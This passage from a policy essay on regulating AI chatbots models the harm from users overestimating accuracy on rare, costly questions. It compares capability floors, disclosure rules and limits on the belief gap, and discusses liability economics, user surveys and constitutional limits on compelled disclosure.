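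The upgrade still helps overall if it gives only a few users false confidence. If a share s of users become overconfident and the rest stay calibrated, the average cost is 136 + 200s, which is below 190 as long as s is less than 27%. The result also depends on the cost of a rare error. If that cost were 3 instead of 10, overconfident users of the better model would have a cost of only 126, compared with 136 for calibrated users. Checking an answer that is right 70% of the time would then not be worth it, so the 85% rule would make calibrated users too careful. With these accuracy rates, an upgrade that causes false confidence does harm only if a rare error costs more than about five times as much as a check.

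A regulator could use at least three kinds of rule to choose between the old model with calibrated users and the better model with overconfident ones.

| Rule | Old model, calibrated users (cost 190) | Better model, overconfident users (cost 336) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability floor: at least 90% right overall | Fails | Passes |
| Claims rule: any stated accuracy must be true | Passes | Passes |
| Gap limit: at most 10 points of overestimation on either kind | Passes | Fails |

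The capability floor blocks the old model, which is right 87% of the time overall, and approves the more accurate one, which is right 93.4% of the time, even though the old model does less harm. A floor for rare questions would work better. If the developer had to reach 85% on those and kept 96% on the common ones, even overconfident users would have a cost of at most 186. The regulator wouldn't need to know what users believed, but it would have to identify the rare, costly questions in advance. This floor would also reject both models in the example, including the one that calibrated users could use at a cost of 136.

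A ban on false claims doesn't help, because the developer can truthfully advertise that the better model is right 93% of the time. The users who expect 92% on rare questions may have believed the advertisement and applied it to every question. A stronger rule could require the developer to show the 70% figure for rare questions beside the average. The cost would fall to 136 if every user read, believed and acted on that figure, but only to 316 if a tenth of them did.

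The gap limit gives the right answer here only because it treats the two kinds of question separately. On average, users expect the model to be right 92% of the time, and it is right 93.4% of the time. A study of overall expectations would therefore find slight underestimation and miss the 22-point overestimation on the questions that matter most.

A gap limit doesn't ensure that a model is accurate. If a model were right half the time on common questions and a fifth of the time on rare ones, and users knew this, there would be no gap. Users would check every answer, at a cost of 1,000, and most would presumably stop using the model. A regulator could mostly leave inaccurate models to the market, but keep a capability test for catastrophic risks, against which the market offers little protection.

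The developer can also close the gap by changing the product. Suppose it automatically checks every rare answer, at a cost of 1 each, and corrects the errors. Users who expect 92% then underestimate the product on those questions, and the total cost is 136 without anyone reading a warning. A gap limit should therefore apply to the finished product and let the developer choose how to comply.

### What economists found about misperceived risk

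Michael Spence analysed a similar problem in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977), which examines markets where buyers misjudge how likely a product is to fail. A maker has a reason to pay for reliability only if buyers notice the improvement and will pay more for it. If they don't notice, competition doesn't produce the right level of reliability.

In the worked example, raising accuracy on rare questions from 60% to 70% saves overconfident users 100. These users expect 92% accuracy both before and after the improvement, so they wouldn't pay extra for it. If it cost the developer 50, the improvement would be well worth making, but the developer would lose money on it.

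The experiment with the diagram tool suggests that real users notice only part of an improvement in reliability. Participants' bids rose by much less than the added reliability was worth to them, so a developer could lose money on an improvement that was worth making.

One remedy is to make the developer pay for failures. It would then gain from every error it prevented, even if users never noticed the improvement. Spence also showed that when buyers dislike risk, compensation insures them, and a fine paid to the state can correct the producer's incentive.

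Compensation has a drawback for AI because users can often prevent the harm themselves. If a developer compensated them for every error, users would have no reason to check anything. In the example, the developer of the better model would face a bill of 336, which it could reduce to 136 by checking the rare answers itself. That works for legal citations, which software can look up, but less well for a patient who left out a symptom, because only the patient knows about it. A fine would be better in such cases, since it gives the developer a reason to prevent errors while users still have a reason to check.

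SAFE AI's liability rule would probably not cover most of this harm. It applies to unintended actions against third parties, such as an agent hacking a company. A lawyer who cites a case the model invented is a user, and the model has taken no action against anyone.

Mitchell Polinsky and William Rogerson argued in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (1983) that the effects of consumer misperception and market power can partly cancel out. Underestimating a product's risks leads people to buy too much of it, while the high price set by a seller with market power leads them to buy too little. Making the seller liable for all harm corrects only the first error, so if the seller has enough market power, it can be better to hold it liable only when it has been careless.

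The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, so market power could matter. If it raises prices and discourages use, correcting users' overestimation of AI might reduce use too much. But many chatbots are free or charge a flat monthly fee, so asking another question, such as one about chest pain, costs the user nothing extra. Price then does little to discourage use, and there is less underuse for overestimation to offset.

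### Objections to a limit on the gap

An average can hide differences between users. Suppose half the users of the better model expect 92% accuracy on rare questions and the other half expect 48%. The average is 70%, which is the true rate, but the half who expect 92% check nothing. If everyone still relies on the common answers, the cost is 236 instead of 136. The regulator should therefore measure how many people would rely on an answer they ought to check, much as the FDA counts people who wrongly choose a drug.

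Such a study doesn't have to be large. If about 27% of users were overconfident, which is the break-even point in the example, a random sample of 300 would estimate the share to within about five percentage points. The regulator would need another 300 people for each group it wanted to examine separately, such as older users or those with limited literacy. Choosing the tasks is harder. A regulator could start with the few that are both common and dangerous, such as deciding whether to go to hospital, and add others as incidents revealed them.

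Frequent updates are a more serious difficulty. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, said in a collection of statements published by Capitol Releases that AI is "hard to measure" and moves faster than any law. A study of new users before release also can't show what people will believe after six months of getting good answers.

A staged release could deal with both problems. The developer would give the new model to a random 5% of existing users, ask them after a week or two what they expect from it on a few critical tasks, and compare their answers with those of people still using the old model. In the example, the developer could release the model to everyone if fewer than 27% had become overconfident. Detecting slow changes in belief would require repeated surveys after that.

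The July FRONTIER text would need only modest changes to allow tests of user beliefs. It already requires the independent organisations that assess developers to submit a plan for their methods and explain how these will keep up with the technology. Their plans could include user surveys for critical tasks. The text also requires a disclosure after a "substantial modification", which includes adding a feature that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Congress could extend this definition to the other triggers suggested earlier for new user tests, such as a new product name.

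Developers would try to game the test. They could pass a limit on overestimation by constantly warning users that a chatbot is unreliable, but such warnings could do harm, like a drug label that frightens everyone away. If the warnings lowered users' expectations in the example from 92% to 80%, users would check all 1,000 answers, at a cost of 1,000, compared with 336 for overconfident users of the better model. A drop to only 86% would change nothing, because users would still check no answers.

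Underestimation can therefore do more harm than overestimation, even though it rarely causes a reported accident. To discourage it, a regulator could limit the gap in both directions, or count unnecessary checks as well as missed errors. The second option is better because it accounts for the stakes. Expecting too little of a chatbot that suggests birthday presents is usually harmless, but someone who distrusts a correct warning against combining two medicines may take both.

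Competition gives developers some reason not to understate what their products can do, since people who expect little of a product may buy another. But a company could avoid losing customers by publishing a pessimistic label for the regulator while still advertising the product optimistically. Participants in the study should therefore see the advertisements as well as the label. The regulator should also choose the questions and keep them secret until the study begins, because otherwise a developer could train its chatbot to admit its limits on exactly the tasks they cover.

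The paternalism objection is that adults should be free to use a product even if other people misunderstand it. If regulators blocked the better model, calibrated users would lose 54 for every 1,000 questions through no fault of their own. This is a good argument against refusing approval when a narrower remedy exists. The developer could add a check to the dangerous questions, or the chatbot could decline to answer them until it had one. Either remedy would leave the other 900 questions unaffected. The objection is a weaker argument against measuring the gap, since someone who accepts a risk only because they misjudged it hasn't really chosen it.

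US law also limits what the government can make companies say. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in advertising if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A requirement to disclose a chatbot's tested error rate for legal citations could meet that standard. A required statement that the chatbot is "unsafe for medical questions" would be much easier to challenge, because the company may dispute that judgment.

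A court can reject even a factual warning for being too large. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule that would have required a health warning to fill a fifth of every advertisement for sugary drinks, partly because the evidence suggested that a smaller warning would work. A regulator could better defend the size it chose if it had tested several sizes on users.

Reports that only the government sees can raise the same problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California probably couldn't make online companies assess and report whether their services might expose children to harmful content, because this required them to give opinions on a controversial subject. A report that 31% of participants expected the chatbot to be right at least 85% of the time is much closer to a statement of fact. Requiring a company to explain why participants believed this, or how dangerous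 the belief was, would be legally riskier.

Congress could reduce the legal risk by having an independent organisation run the survey and by not prescribing any wording. A developer with too large a gap could then change the product, the name or the label. It might still argue that the government was using approval to control its speech, but its case would be weaker than that of a company ordered to print a particular sentence, especially if the developer could have passed by adding a citation check.

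States might act before Congress does. According to BillTrack50's summary, the July FRONTIER bill would override some state laws on AI developers but leave states their authority over consumer protection. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the current proposals would override stronger state laws. California could therefore ask chatbot companies for evidence about users' beliefs even if the federal regulator examined only catastrophic risk.
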